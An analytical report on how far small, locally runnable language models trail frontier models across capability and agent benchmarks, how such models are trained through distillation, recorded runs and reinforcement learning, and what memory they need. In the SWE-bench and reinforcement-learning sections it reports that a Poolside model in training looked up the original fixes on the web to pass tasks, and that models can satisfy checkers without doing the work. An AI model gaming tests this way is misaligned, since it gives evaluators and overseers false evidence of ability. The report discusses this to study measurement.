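Epoch AI does not seem to have updated its graphics-card estimate, but it has since published scores for many models on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Some of these models are small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, so we can calculate how far they lag behind the best models.

| Small model | Released | Index score | First model of any size to reach it | Lag |
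|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 122.5 | GPT-4, March 2023 | 15 months |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 131.1 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 6 months |
| Magistral Small, 24B | June 2025 | 133.2 | o1-preview, September 2024 | 9 months |
| Qwen3.5 Flash, 35B-A3B | February 2026 | 144.9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | 11 months |

The latest lag, 11 months, is near the top of the range from 2025. This may be an overestimate, because many good small models have no score on this index and one of them could have reached 144.9 earlier. The score is also uncertain. Its interval runs from 141 to 151, which includes the scores of both o1 from December 2024 and GPT-5 Pro from October 2025. The four lags show no clear trend, but they don't support the idea that small models had nearly caught up by early 2026.

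### Open-weight models of any size

The shorter lags often quoted for open-weight models include models of any size. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged three months. In a later analysis covering January to May 2026, it estimated four months.

For each day in that period, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and looked for the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag by this test is four months. It rises to six under a stricter test, which requires the open-weight model to have the higher estimated score. The table above uses the stricter test, and the most recent small model in it trailed by 11 months.

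Even this comparison probably understates the difference that size makes. Epoch AI averaged the lag over every day, including the days before the next good open-weight model came out, while the table lists each model's lag on its release day, when it is shortest.

The open-weight models behind the four-month figure are much too large for a consumer card. Kimi K2.5, for example, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, has about a trillion parameters. Small models can catch up with them quickly. According to Raj, Qwen3.6-27B, which Alibaba released less than three months after Kimi K2.5, scores 38 on the 2026 version of the Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi K2.5 scores 36. But Muse Glimmer, released in August, scores 35, so it had not quite matched Kimi K2.5 after six months.

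Estimates of the lag on cyber tasks have the same limitation. The UK AI Security Institute put the lag for open-weight models at 4 to 7 months in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at 6 to 7 months in October, based on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber ability. A defender can use these estimates to judge how soon a well-equipped group could download a model with a given ability, but not when a model with that ability will run on an ordinary laptop.

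Epoch AI says its general estimate may be too short because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, and because leading companies do not always release their best models.

### Lags on agent benchmarks

The table applies the method to agent benchmarks. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent fixes reported faults in real software projects. Terminal-Bench consists of command-line tasks, and OSWorld-Verified tests whether an agent can operate a desktop computer. All scores come from the models' developers. The table excludes results that relied on several parallel attempts or a specially built harness.

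| Test | Small model | Score | First model of any size to reach it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Devstral Small, 24B, May 2025 | 46.8% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 7 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | gpt-oss-20B, August 2025 | 60.7% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 5 months |
| SWE-bench Verified | Devstral Small 2, 24B, December 2025 | 68.0% | o3, April 2025 | 8 months |
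| SWE-bench Verified | Qwen3.6-27B, April 2026 | 77.2% | Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | 7 months |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Qwen3.6-27B, April 2026 | 59.3% | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| OSWorld-Verified | Muse Glimmer, 30B, August 2026 | 65.9% | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 8 months |

The table starts in 2025 because developers of small models rarely reported such scores before then. The lags of 5 to 8 months are similar to Epoch AI's 2025 figures for exam questions. This is somewhat surprising, given how badly small models do on AgentFloor's longer tasks. One explanation is that developers compete on these particular benchmarks and train their models for this kind of work.

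Qwen3.6-27B outscored Muse Glimmer on OSWorld-Verified. Its score of 75.6% was also slightly above the 75.0% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.4 seven weeks before Qwen3.6-27B came out, which would mean almost no lag. This is so far out of line with Qwen3.6-27B's other lags that someone should repeat the test independently before a forecaster relies on the result.

Small models can be only months behind and still be clearly worse than the best models available. Neoteric (2026) compares Qwen3.6-27B's 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified with 87.6% for Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had released six days earlier. Gaps tend to shrink as the best models approach 100%, so this may partly explain the narrowing from more than 25 points a year before, which the blog calls an inflection point. On Terminal-Bench, where there was more room to improve, Qwen3.6-27B scored about 16 points below GPT-5.4, which llmx-tech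 lists at 75.1.

### Faults in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified has the longest record of these tests, but it has serious faults. In 2026, OpenAI, which helped create it, audited 138 of its 500 problems, choosing ones that models often failed. It reported that at least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training.

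If that is right, about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the faulty ones would score about 84%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 87.6%, so it must have passed some of the faulty problems, perhaps because its solutions happened to match what the tests checked for, or because it had seen the problems in training. Differences between scores near the top are therefore weak evidence of differences in skill.

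Agents can also look up the answers. According to The Decoder's *Poolside's Laguna S 2.1 is a small open-weight coding model*, a model in training at the US company Poolside searched the web for the original fix in more than half of its attempts at SWE-Bench tasks. A small change to the prompt brought the rate below 2%. An evaluator who allows web access and does not read the transcripts could count these attempts as successes.

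Test problems that leaked into training data probably make the lag look shorter, as they do with halving times. If the larger model's score is inflated too, the two errors partly cancel. Newer and harder tests help show how much leaks distort the measured lag.

### Newer coding tests and Laguna S 2.1

Laguna S 2.1, the model Poolside was training, came out in July 2026. It has 118B parameters, 8B of them active, which puts it well above the 40B limit, though it runs on a single desktop machine. The table combines scores from Poolside (2026) with two small models' scores from Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). SWE-Bench Pro and DeepSWE are newer tests of software work.

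| Model | Size | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer | 30B | 51.7% | 51.2% | no score |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27B | 60.7% | 50.2% | no score |
| Laguna S 2.1 | 118B-A8B | 70.2% | 59.4% | 40.4% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro Max | 1.6T-A49B | 64.0% | 55.4% | 9.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | not disclosed | 80.4% | 63.2% | 54.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna Max | not disclosed | 82.5% | no score | 67.0% |

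The measured gap between a model and the best one can change greatly with the choice of test. DeepSeek V4-Pro Max, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is 8 points behind Claude Sonnet 5 on SWE-Bench Pro and 45 points behind on DeepSWE. Poolside prefers DeepSWE because its scores are more spread out, though Poolside's own model also does well on it. A small model that looks seven months behind on SWE-bench Verified could be much further behind on DeepSWE, but neither small model in the table has a DeepSWE score.

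Laguna S 2.1 scores fairly close to Claude Sonnet 5 and is small enough to run on one desktop machine. Three months earlier, Poolside's 225B model had scored only 44.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1. However, Poolside ran Laguna in its own harness and used the highest publicly available score for each competitor, so the models were not tested under the same conditions. The Decoder reports that Laguna can stray from the required format in unfamiliar harnesses. Without step-by-step reasoning, its score also falls from 70.2% to 60.4% on Terminal-Bench and from 40.4% to 16.5% on DeepSWE.

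Thinking Machines Lab says that its Inkling 2 Mini, released on 20 November 2026, beats Qwen3.8-27B on coding tests at about a sixth of the cost per task (Faisal, 2026, *Thinking Machines Ships Inkling 2 Mini*). These are the company's own results, and they compare two small models, so they don't measure how far Inkling 2 Mini trails the best models.

### Tool-calling tests

The same small models score very differently on two tests of tool use. MCP Atlas tests whether an agent can find and combine the right tools across many connected services, and τ³-Banking simulates customer service at a bank. The scores are again from Hugging Face.

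| Model | MCP Atlas | τ³-Banking |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer, 30B | 75.5% | 23.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.5% | 16.7% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 54.2% | 15.1% |

Muse Glimmer passes three-quarters of one test but only a quarter of the other, so a single lag for "tool use" makes little sense. Both tests are also too new to measure lags over several years.

Even the best of these small models would miss an 80% pass mark on MCP Atlas, but in AgentFloor a 3B model cleared 80% on single tool calls. The type of tool task seems to matter more here than tool use itself.

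### Time horizons

Percentage scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare because the tasks differ in difficulty. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, instead measures the length of task that an agent can complete. It records how long skilled people take on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and has the agent attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve showing how the agent's chance of success falls as the human time grows. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the fitted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%. Both horizons are in human time, so they do not measure how long the agent takes.

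The two horizons can differ by more than a factor of ten. On METR's original set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. If the chance of an error per minute of work were constant, the 80% horizon would be about 32% of the 50% horizon, or an hour and a half. The measured 80% horizon is less than a third of that. The model must fail some fairly short tasks and pass some very long ones, so length is only part of what makes a task hard for it.

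METR does not seem to have published a time horizon for any current model that fits on one consumer graphics card. The nearest result is for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters that Moonshot released in November 2025. It reportedly had time horizons of 58 minutes at a 50% success rate and 15 minutes at 80%, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released a little over eight months earlier, in February 2025.

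On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, Kimi K2 Thinking scores 145.6. The best models passed that score in April 2025, so Kimi K2 Thinking trails them by less than seven months on this measure. As expected, the open-weight model appears further behind on long tasks than on a mix of benchmarks, but one pair of models can't establish a general difference, especially as METR's estimates have wide margins of error.

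The required success rate also changes how far behind a model looks. Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2 Thinking came out in the same month. At the usual 50% success rate, Claude's horizon was five times as long as Kimi's, but at 80% it was less than twice as long. A company that needs an agent to succeed four times in five could not trust either model with more than about half an hour of work.

The closest substitute for small models is the study by Khanal and colleagues, in which Qwen3 30B passed most of the shortest tasks but only about a third of those that take a person over two hours. The task length at which it succeeds half the time must lie between these, but the study didn't use METR's tasks or harness, so the figure can't be compared with Claude's 4 hours 49 minutes. Until someone runs current small models on METR's tasks, any time horizon quoted for them is a guess based on other tests.

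### Independent tests of Muse Glimmer

When Meta released Muse Glimmer, DataNorth's *Meta releases Muse Glimmer* noted that no third party had reproduced the company's results. Raj's analysis for Artificial Analysis, which had access to the model before release, gives independent scores on some of the same tests. They match Meta's table after rounding, at 52% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 24% on τ³-Banking. Meta may have copied these figures from Artificial Analysis, so the match is not evidence that Meta's other scores are reliable.

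The independent results are much less favourable to Muse Glimmer on office work. GDPval-AA gives an agent realistic professional tasks and rates the results on a scale where the human baseline is 1,000. Muse Glimmer scores 953, compared with 1,141 for Qwen3.6-27B and 1,004 for the far larger Kimi K2.5. If the ratings follow the usual Elo formula, evaluators would prefer Qwen's work to Muse Glimmer's about three times in four.

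Muse Glimmer is therefore the best of the three small models on both tool-calling tests, but it is well behind Qwen on office work. It also has a high rate of confident wrong answers. On a test of factual knowledge, its hallucination rate was 82%, compared with 49% for Qwen3.6-27B. Such a model may fail to look something up when it needs to.

### Small models on a developer's own laptop

In November 2026, a developer tested three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a MacBook Pro with 36 GB of memory, using 138 checks with answers fixed in advance. The models were E4B (8B parameters in total), a 12B model, and the mixture-of-experts 26B-A4B. The developer ran each model with and without step-by-step reasoning.

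Tool calls almost always worked. The developer described three functions and asked 14 questions, some of which needed no function. E4B and the 26B model got all 14 right in both settings. The 12B model missed one in each setting because it looked up a software project under the wrong owner's name, although the question gave the right one.

The agent loop was less reliable. Only E4B attempted its six checks, because by then the laptop had too little free memory for the other two models. E4B passed three with reasoning off and five with it on. With so few checks, the 95% intervals for those pass rates are 19% to 81% and 44% to 97%, so the results are weak evidence about how often it would fail. Even 14 correct tool calls out of 14 fall just short of an 80% pass mark by the rule given earlier.

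On the 87 checks that all three models attempted, size made little difference. With reasoning off, E4B passed 80 and the other two passed 84 each. Most of the checks were short jobs, such as extracting data from a sentence or writing a small function, and were too easy to separate the models.

SvelteBench, a test of short coding tasks, has the same problem at the top of its ranking. A compressed Qwen3.6-27B running locally scored 93.3%, the same as the much newer and larger Claude Opus 5.5, while 31 other models scored 100%. On a test like this, a small model may appear to have no lag. The hosted version of Gemma 4 31B scored 100%, but its compressed local version scored 93.3%, so a model's score on a provider's server may not exactly match its score on a laptop.

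The reasoning setting changed the laptop results more than model size did. Turning reasoning on raised E4B's score on database queries from five out of eight to all eight. But it cut the 26B model's score on writing functions from ten out of ten to five, and increased the time taken from 51 seconds to 14 minutes. E4B wrote eight of the ten functions correctly with reasoning on, so an analyst who tested the 26B model only in that setting would conclude that it was worse than E4B at writing functions.

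## How small models are trained to use tools and to persist

Small models have recently trailed the best models by about 5 to 8 months on agent benchmarks. Whether they keep up depends on what has been improving them. Developers use four main methods: they train a small model on far more text than is usual for its size, distil it from a larger model, fine-tune it on recorded runs of tool use, and have it practise on tasks whose outcome a program can check. For distillation and recorded runs, the small model needs a better large model to learn from, while practice mainly requires more tasks and computing power.

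### More text and a larger teacher

In pre-training, a model learns language, facts and code by predicting the next token across a large amount of text. A common rule of thumb is that training on about 20 tokens per parameter produces the best model for a fixed amount of training compute. Developers of small models go far past this ratio because a small model costs less to run. labindex, an online index of AI companies, reports that Poolside trained its Laguna models on more than 30 trillion tokens. If that figure applies to the smallest Laguna model, which has 33B parameters, it was trained on about 900 tokens per parameter.

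Longer training alone can't keep shrinking models for long. If training compute stays fixed, each halving of model size requires twice as much text, so three more halvings from 30 trillion tokens would take 240 trillion. Even then, the smaller model would probably be worse, because each extra token helps less the further a developer goes past the best ratio of text to model size. Longer training also seems to help little with obscure facts, since Li found that newer models of a given size barely improved on them.

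In logit distillation, a small model (the student) learns to match the probabilities that a larger model (the teacher) gave to every possible next token. This provides more information per token than ordinary text, which shows only which token came next. A company has these probabilities for its own models, and anyone can compute them for an open-weight model, but providers of closed models rarely release them in full.

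*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "small model learnability gap", in which small student models learn more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long reasoning.

### Learning from recorded runs

To teach a small model to use tools, a developer has a large model carry out tasks, records all its reasoning, tool calls and results, and usually keeps only the successful runs. The developer then fine-tunes the small model to produce the same reasoning and calls given the same history. The small model learns the request format, which tool suits which situation, and the usual order of steps.

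*A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) points out that the recordings cover only situations the teacher got into. If the airline agent's teacher never copied a booking reference wrongly, the recordings contain no example of what to do after that mistake. A student that makes it has to act in a situation it has never seen, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

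Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, found that small models fine-tuned on successful runs by GPT-4.1 often get stuck repeating themselves. They scored each turn from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembled the most similar earlier turn in the same run. The small models scored much higher than GPT-4.1, coming close to 0.9. The difference grew as models got smaller, from 4B to 0.6B parameters, and as runs got longer. It also appeared on tasks from the training data, so unfamiliar tasks can't be the whole explanation.

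Their remedy has the student attempt the tasks, then trains it to prefer the teacher's runs to its own. The strength of the correction depends on a margin

f = c × (α × max(0, ΔS) + (1 − α) × W).

Here ΔS is how much more the student repeats itself than the teacher does, W is 1 if the student's answer differs from the teacher's and 0 otherwise, and c and α are constants. A run that is both repetitive and wrong gets the strongest correction. Cao and colleagues report less repetition and higher success rates in eight models from 0.6B to 8B parameters.

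Recorded runs can also teach habits that only suit a large model. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B on Qwen3-32B's successful runs at answering questions that combine several facts. The student scored 47.9%, compared with 60.3% for the teacher. It also searched less than the teacher (1.89 times per question compared with 3.02), although it knew less. The teacher often answered partly from memory, so a student trained on its runs can learn to skip searches it needs.

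In on-policy distillation, the student acts and the teacher guides it through the situations its own actions lead to. In *Persistent Teacher Anchoring for Tool-Using Agents* (2026), for example, the student proposes each part of a run and the teacher accepts or corrects it. This deals with the missing examples, but the teacher has to be available throughout training.

The teacher's guidance can also be poor. *SOD* (2026) finds that tool results can quickly push a small model into situations where the teacher is unreliable too. It gives the teacher less weight at steps where the two models differ widely. *Harness-Aware Distillation for Small Language Model Agents* (2026) attributes some disappointing results to ignoring the harness. The harness stays the same when the student replaces the teacher, so the student does not need to learn what the harness already does.

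### Practice on tasks with a checkable outcome

In reinforcement learning, the developer supplies tasks, an environment for the model to act in, and a checker that scores the result. The model attempts each task several times. GRPO, a common method, then makes the model more likely to repeat attempts that scored above the average for that task and less likely to repeat those that scored below it. If every attempt gets the same score, the model learns nothing from that task.

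If a model makes G attempts and each succeeds with probability q, the chance that the group contains both successes and failures is

1 − q^G − (1 − q)^G.

Suppose an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and makes a group of eight attempts at each task. 97% of groups give it something to learn from when tasks take 20 steps, but only about 5% do when tasks take 100 steps.

A small model learns very slowly from long tasks unless it can already complete some of them. Developers often fine-tune the model on recorded runs first so that it sometimes succeeds, then gradually lengthen the tasks. *KLong* (2026), for example, fine-tunes on sections of long runs, then raises the time limit in stages during reinforcement learning. Partial credit also helps because two failed attempts can then get different scores.

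A model can also learn to satisfy the checker without doing the work. According to Poolside's *Introducing Laguna S 2.1* (2026), the model rarely did this early in post-training, the training that follows pre-training, but as training went on it commonly searched the web for the original SWE-bench fixes. The method also works best where a program can judge success, as a test suite can for a software fix. No comparable program can check whether a report is well argued.

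*T1* (2026) compares training on recorded runs with training through practice (reinforcement learning) on one model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Fine-tuning on recorded runs raised its Terminal-Bench 2.1 score by 5.6 points to 49.4%, and reinforcement learning added another 14.6 points, nearly three-quarters of the total gain. However, this model is three times the size limit for a small model, and a weaker one might depend more on the recordings to get started.

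### AgenticQwen

In *AgenticQwen* (April 2026), Lyu, Wang and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to two models small enough for a consumer device, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. They found that one round of training helped little, even with more data, because the generated tasks were too alike. They therefore built two loops that produce harder tasks after each round.

One loop starts from the maths problems the model failed. Qwen3-235B, a much larger model, rewrites them into harder versions or moves them into settings such as physics. It then solves each new problem three times, and the problem stays in the training set only if all three answers agree.

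The other loop produces agent tasks. It begins with simple sequences, such as finding a flight, booking it and confirming. After each round, the large model adds branches. For example, if the flight is sold out, the agent has to look for a train. The large model then writes a new task where that branch is the correct one, with a matching database, user request and set of rules.

Some simulated users try to mislead the agent. In one example, a coach wants to nominate a player for a state team and claims that the academic office has confirmed the player's eligibility. The records show a grade average of 2.8, below the required 3.0, and a disciplinary hold. The agent passes only if it refuses the nomination but still makes the permitted update to the player's profile.

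Training used about 100,000 examples. Qwen3-235B simulated the users and the tools, and scored each run by the share of subgoals completed. The table gives the results on two outside benchmarks: TAU-2, which simulates customer service, and the multi-turn part of BFCL-V4, which tests tool calls.

| Test | 8B before | 8B after | 30B before | 30B after | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-2, airline | 14.5% | 40.5% | 32.0% | 42.0% | 47.5% |
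| TAU-2, telecom | 7.9% | 53.5% | 31.6% | 52.6% | 53.2% |
| TAU-2, retail | 31.6% | 60.3% | 55.3% | 60.5% | 68.0% |
| BFCL, basic | 35.5% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 60.0% | 58.5% |
| BFCL, missing tool | 35.0% | 47.5% | 14.0% | 52.0% | 47.5% |
| BFCL, missing detail | 20.5% | 33.5% | 28.0% | 29.0% | 35.0% |
| BFCL, long context | 21.5% | 40.5% | 45.5% | 55.5% | 54.0% |
| Average | 23.8% | 47.4% | 36.2% | 50.2% | 52.0% |

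The training doubled the 8B model's average score, closing 84% of its gap to Qwen3-235B. Its telecom score rose from 7.9% to 53.5%, so the original model must have had the capacity for this kind of work but lacked practice. But the training hardly improved the 30B model on requests that leave out a necessary detail.

If the pass mark were an average of 45%, the smallest of these Qwen models to pass would fall from 235B to 8B parameters, a 29-fold reduction within one generation of models. This is not a reliable yearly rate, because much of it is probably the one-off gain from training a neglected skill. At a pass mark of 80%, none of the models would pass any test in the table, before or after the training.

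Lyu and colleagues stopped after three more rounds because the scores were approaching those of Qwen3-235B and they expected smaller gains. Their method may partly explain the levelling off. They kept an agent task only if a strong model could solve it, so that model's ability limited how hard the tasks could get. They also acknowledge that using one family of models to write, simulate and score the tasks may introduce bias.

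### Muse Glimmer's three phases

Meta trained its 30B model, Muse Glimmer, with all of these methods except possibly the very long pre-training, for which it gives no token count. Meta's announcement, reprinted by IT-Online, describes three phases.

Meta pre-trained Muse Glimmer on the outputs of the larger Muse Spark through logit distillation, using a data mix similar to Muse Spark's. In mid-training, Meta used longer texts, more examples of agent work and more detailed reasoning, alongside ordinary data. In post-training, it combined fine-tuning on examples, on-policy distillation and reinforcement learning across general, reasoning, coding and agent tasks. Meta says this training included diagnosing a failed tool call and trying again, where an untrained model might stop.

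The teacher was therefore involved from the first phase to the last. The announcement gives no scores for the model after each phase, so it is hard to tell how much of Muse Glimmer's ability came from Muse Spark and how much from its own practice.

### Training a model to persist

Poolside makes the strongest claim that a model's behaviour can matter as much as its size. Pengming Wang, who co-heads its applied research, says the company improved Laguna S 2.1 by making it check its work more, persist longer and avoid "declaring victory early", not necessarily by making it more intelligent. Earlier Laguna models would stop when only some tests passed, or drop an approach two steps before it would have worked.

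This is the developer's own claim, and Laguna S 2.1, with 118B parameters, is not a small model by the definition used here. It is 3.6 times the size of Laguna XS 2.1, which Poolside trained on the same pre-training data. The two models differ in both size and post-training, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of each. The comparison with Poolside's older 225B model supports the claim better, because Laguna S 2.1 scores much higher at about half the size, but Poolside also changed the training recipe in other ways.

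During reinforcement learning, Poolside gave the model much longer time limits, more tokens per turn and more turns per task, which it calls "likely one reason for its persistence". The main coding benchmarks also allowed up to 500 steps and five or six hours per task. A user who sets a tight limit would benefit less from a persistent model.

Persistence can also waste effort, as one of Poolside's own examples shows. The company had Laguna speed up its agent software in a loop that pushed the model to keep improving it. The fastest version came on the ninth of twenty attempts. The last eleven made the software no faster and reduced its memory use only slightly. Poolside presents this as an example of a model that doesn't give up, but some of the persistence came from the loop.

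Dang, Just and Jia (*Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, 2026) ran a more controlled test on a smaller model. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on recordings of DeepSeek-V3.2 working at the command line and varied only how much of each recording they kept. Each resulting model then attempted every Terminal-Bench task eight times.

| Tokens kept per recording | Successful attempts | Successes after recovering from a failure | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved at least 6 times in 8 | Training time |
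|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 61 | 24 | 4 | 10 hours |
| 8,000 | 97 | 72 | 25 | 8 | 22 hours |
| 12,000 | 111 | 82 | 29 | 9 | 35 hours |
| 16,000 | 110 | 83 | 26 | 9 | 51 hours |

Longer recordings helped up to 12,000 tokens, and most of the added successes came from runs in which the agent hit a problem and recovered. At 16,000 tokens, the number of successes stopped rising and successful runs got longer, from an average of 10.8 rounds to 12.7. Dang and colleagues call this over-persistence. The evidence for it is weaker than for the gains up to 12,000 tokens, because their margins of error come from repeating the tests, not the training. The difference of three tasks between the last two rows could be due to chance.

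Selective training gave better results. The student trained first on the beginnings of all recordings, then only on the later parts to which it already assigned the highest probability. This raised the number of successful attempts at 16,000 tokens from 110 to 126. With half of the long recordings, the student still reached 122. Long examples can therefore help a small model if they stay close to what it can already do.

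### Does reinforcement learning lengthen the tasks?

The study by Dang and colleagues used imitation only. A clean test of reinforcement learning would measure a small model's success at several task lengths before and after training, and nobody seems to have published one for realistic agent work. The closest is AgenticQwen, whose 8B model rose from 31.6% to 60.3% on TAU-2's retail tasks. If the chance of error were the same at every step, this gain would let the model do tasks about 2.3 times as long at the same success rate. The figure is 2.1 for airline tasks and 4.1 for telecom. These estimates are rough because the training may have fixed errors unrelated to task length.

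*SERO* (2026) reports results by plan length for household tasks in a text simulation. It adds a new technique to an existing form of reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar tasks, success rose from 89.0% to 95.2% for plans of up to five steps, and from 83.5% to 87.3% for plans of seven or more. On familiar tasks, it rose by 7 to 8 points for the shorter plans but stayed at 90% for the longest. Both versions used reinforcement learning, so these figures measure only the effect of the added technique. The 3.8-point gain on long plans in unfamiliar tasks is also smaller than the 6-point margin of uncertainty in the score without the technique.

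Experiments with chained maths problems suggest that a developer who wants an agent to finish long tasks has to train it on long tasks. In *R-Horizon* (2025), reinforcement learning on single competition problems raised a model's score on such problems by 36.6 points, but its score on pairs that it had to solve in sequence rose by only 9.1. If a pair were no harder than two separate problems, the gain would have been at least 13.4 points, since 0.366² is 0.134, so practice on single problems carried over poorly. *h1* (2025) trained a model on chains that gradually got longer. This beat ordinary training even when each model had 128 attempts at a problem, so the model seems to have gained an ability that more retries could not provide.

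### What size still limits

Even after training, a small model has room for fewer facts than a large one, and a search tool makes up for this only if the model uses it well. The 1.7B student described above had a search tool and still trailed its teacher by 12 points.

AgenticQwen's results on search are mixed too. On XBench, training raised the 30B model's score from 30% to 47%, almost level with Qwen3-235B's 48%. Training closed about half of the gap to the larger model on WebWalker, but only a quarter on BFCL's web search test, where the 30B model scored 37.5% and Qwen3-235B scored 46.5%. Lyu and colleagues suggest that their models' 40,000-token context limit held them back, because search results fill the context quickly. The models were also trained on fewer than 10,000 search examples, and the study did not separate the effects of the two.

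Small models can have long contexts. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* reports that Muse Glimmer handles about 131,000 tokens and that the similar-sized Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 models handle twice as many. But a model with a longer context doesn't always use long texts better. In Meta's own tests, Muse Glimmer scored 80.0% on questions about long documents, while Qwen3.6-27B scored 73.3%. Willette and colleagues found that small models also lose track of records in long lists.

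Outside memory can replace part of a long context. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) notes that task length and context length can vary independently, because a harness can summarise earlier steps. On a BFCL test in which the agent works from a running summary of earlier conversations, training raised AgenticQwen's 30B model from 23.2% to 48.4%, slightly above Qwen3-235B's 47.1%. Mittal found that shortened histories made agents worse, so summaries probably help only when a model has learned to use them.

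Memory can also make up for poor recovery from errors. *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026) turns successful runs by GPT-5 mini into notes for models of 4B to 8B, with no further training. The notes include overall strategies, worked examples of subtasks and, after a failed tool call, advice on using that tool. Average accuracy rose by 27.2 points on AppWorld, 11.2 on an older version of BFCL and 3.4 on ToolSandbox, with the largest gains for 4B models. In the study by Khanal and colleagues, the notes that agents kept for themselves did not help. GPT-5 mini's notes may have worked better because they came from a model that had already completed tasks successfully.

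### Copying and practice

If small models mainly copy larger ones, they can improve only as long as better teacher models appear and developers can use them. Small models could go on improving without new teachers if their gains come mainly from better data and practice.

There is plenty of evidence that small models copy the models used to train them. Muse Glimmer learned from Muse Spark in its first phase, and AgenticQwen's performance levelled off near that of the model that wrote its tasks. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compared a 32B coding model with its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose recorded runs it was trained on. The smaller model used the teacher's full range of actions but varied them less. However, its successful runs shared 20.4% of the teacher's patterns of tool use and its failed runs 19.3%, so resembling the teacher more closely made almost no difference to success.

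Practice also produces gains that copying can't explain. After training, AgenticQwen's 30B model beat Qwen3-235B on three of the seven tests in the table, and the tiny ZeroHero agents sometimes beat the models that supplied their demonstrations. Some of the best practice tasks don't need a teacher. Poolside's largest source of software tasks is about 38,000 real code changes from about 17,000 projects, and a test suite can check many such tasks.

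| Situation | If small models mainly copy | If small models mainly practise |
|---|---|---|
| Large models improve and developers can learn from them | The lag stays about the same | The lag stays about the same, unless practice helps small models more |
| Developers lose access to the best teachers | The lag grows | The lag changes little on tasks a program can check |
| The best models stop improving | Small models catch up until size limits them | Small models catch up on checkable tasks, even without a teacher |

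Both explanations currently predict a fairly steady lag, because large models also train through practice. *T1*'s 122B model gained about 20 points from its training, so there is little reason to assume that these methods favour small models. A forecaster therefore can't use a steady past lag to determine which explanation is right. Distinguishing them would take a change in access, or a small model that kept improving with no larger model writing, playing or judging its tasks.

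Losing access to closed teachers would affect developers differently. Meta and Alibaba have their own large models. Others can use open-weight teachers such as DeepSeek-V3.2, which nobody can withdraw. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Meta also plans to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. A developer who had to switch from a closed teacher to an open one might therefore fall behind by about that much, or more if the open-weight models had been learning from closed ones.

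The most likely explanation is a mixture of the two. A teacher gives a small model its general knowledge and enough skill to succeed sometimes, and practice makes those successes more reliable. Small models should then depend least on new teachers for short, structured tool use, where they already succeed often enough to learn from their own attempts. They rarely succeed on long tasks without help, so losing access to new teachers would probably slow progress more there.

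## Working out what hardware a model needs

A small model is useful only on a machine that can hold it and run it fast enough. Three short calculations give the memory the model needs, the speed at which it generates text, and the time it takes to finish a task. Memory is a hard limit, because a model that doesn't fit in a device's fast memory runs very slowly or not at all.

### Memory

A model's parameters take up

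parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

bytes. A 30B model therefore needs 60 GB at 16 bits and 15 GB at 4 bits. Real "4-bit" files are larger, because compression programs keep some parts of the model at higher precision and store extra numbers for scaling. About 1.8B of Muse Glimmer's 29.6B parameters belong to an image encoder that comes in a separate file. The other 27.8B would take 55.6 GB at 16 bits, which fits the figure of over 55 GB in The Indian Express (2026). Meta's 16.8 GB file works out at 4.8 bits per parameter. A larger file of 19.7 GB, at 5.7 bits, cuts the average loss of accuracy from 1.0% to 0.2%.

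The model also needs memory for its context. For every token it has processed, it keeps numbers called keys and values, so that it doesn't have to process that token again. This store, the KV cache, takes up

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens.

Muse Glimmer has 2 key-value heads per layer. For each token, each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers each, at 2 bytes per number, so one token takes 1,024 bytes per layer. Of the model's 52 layers, 13 keep the whole context and 39 keep only the last 2,048 tokens. At 131,072 tokens, the key-value cache takes 1.8 GB, the same figure the newsletter digdeeptech gives. If all 52 layers kept the whole context, with separate keys and values for each of the model's 32 attention heads, the cache would take 112 GB. Two models with the same number of parameters can therefore need very different amounts of memory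 for a long task.

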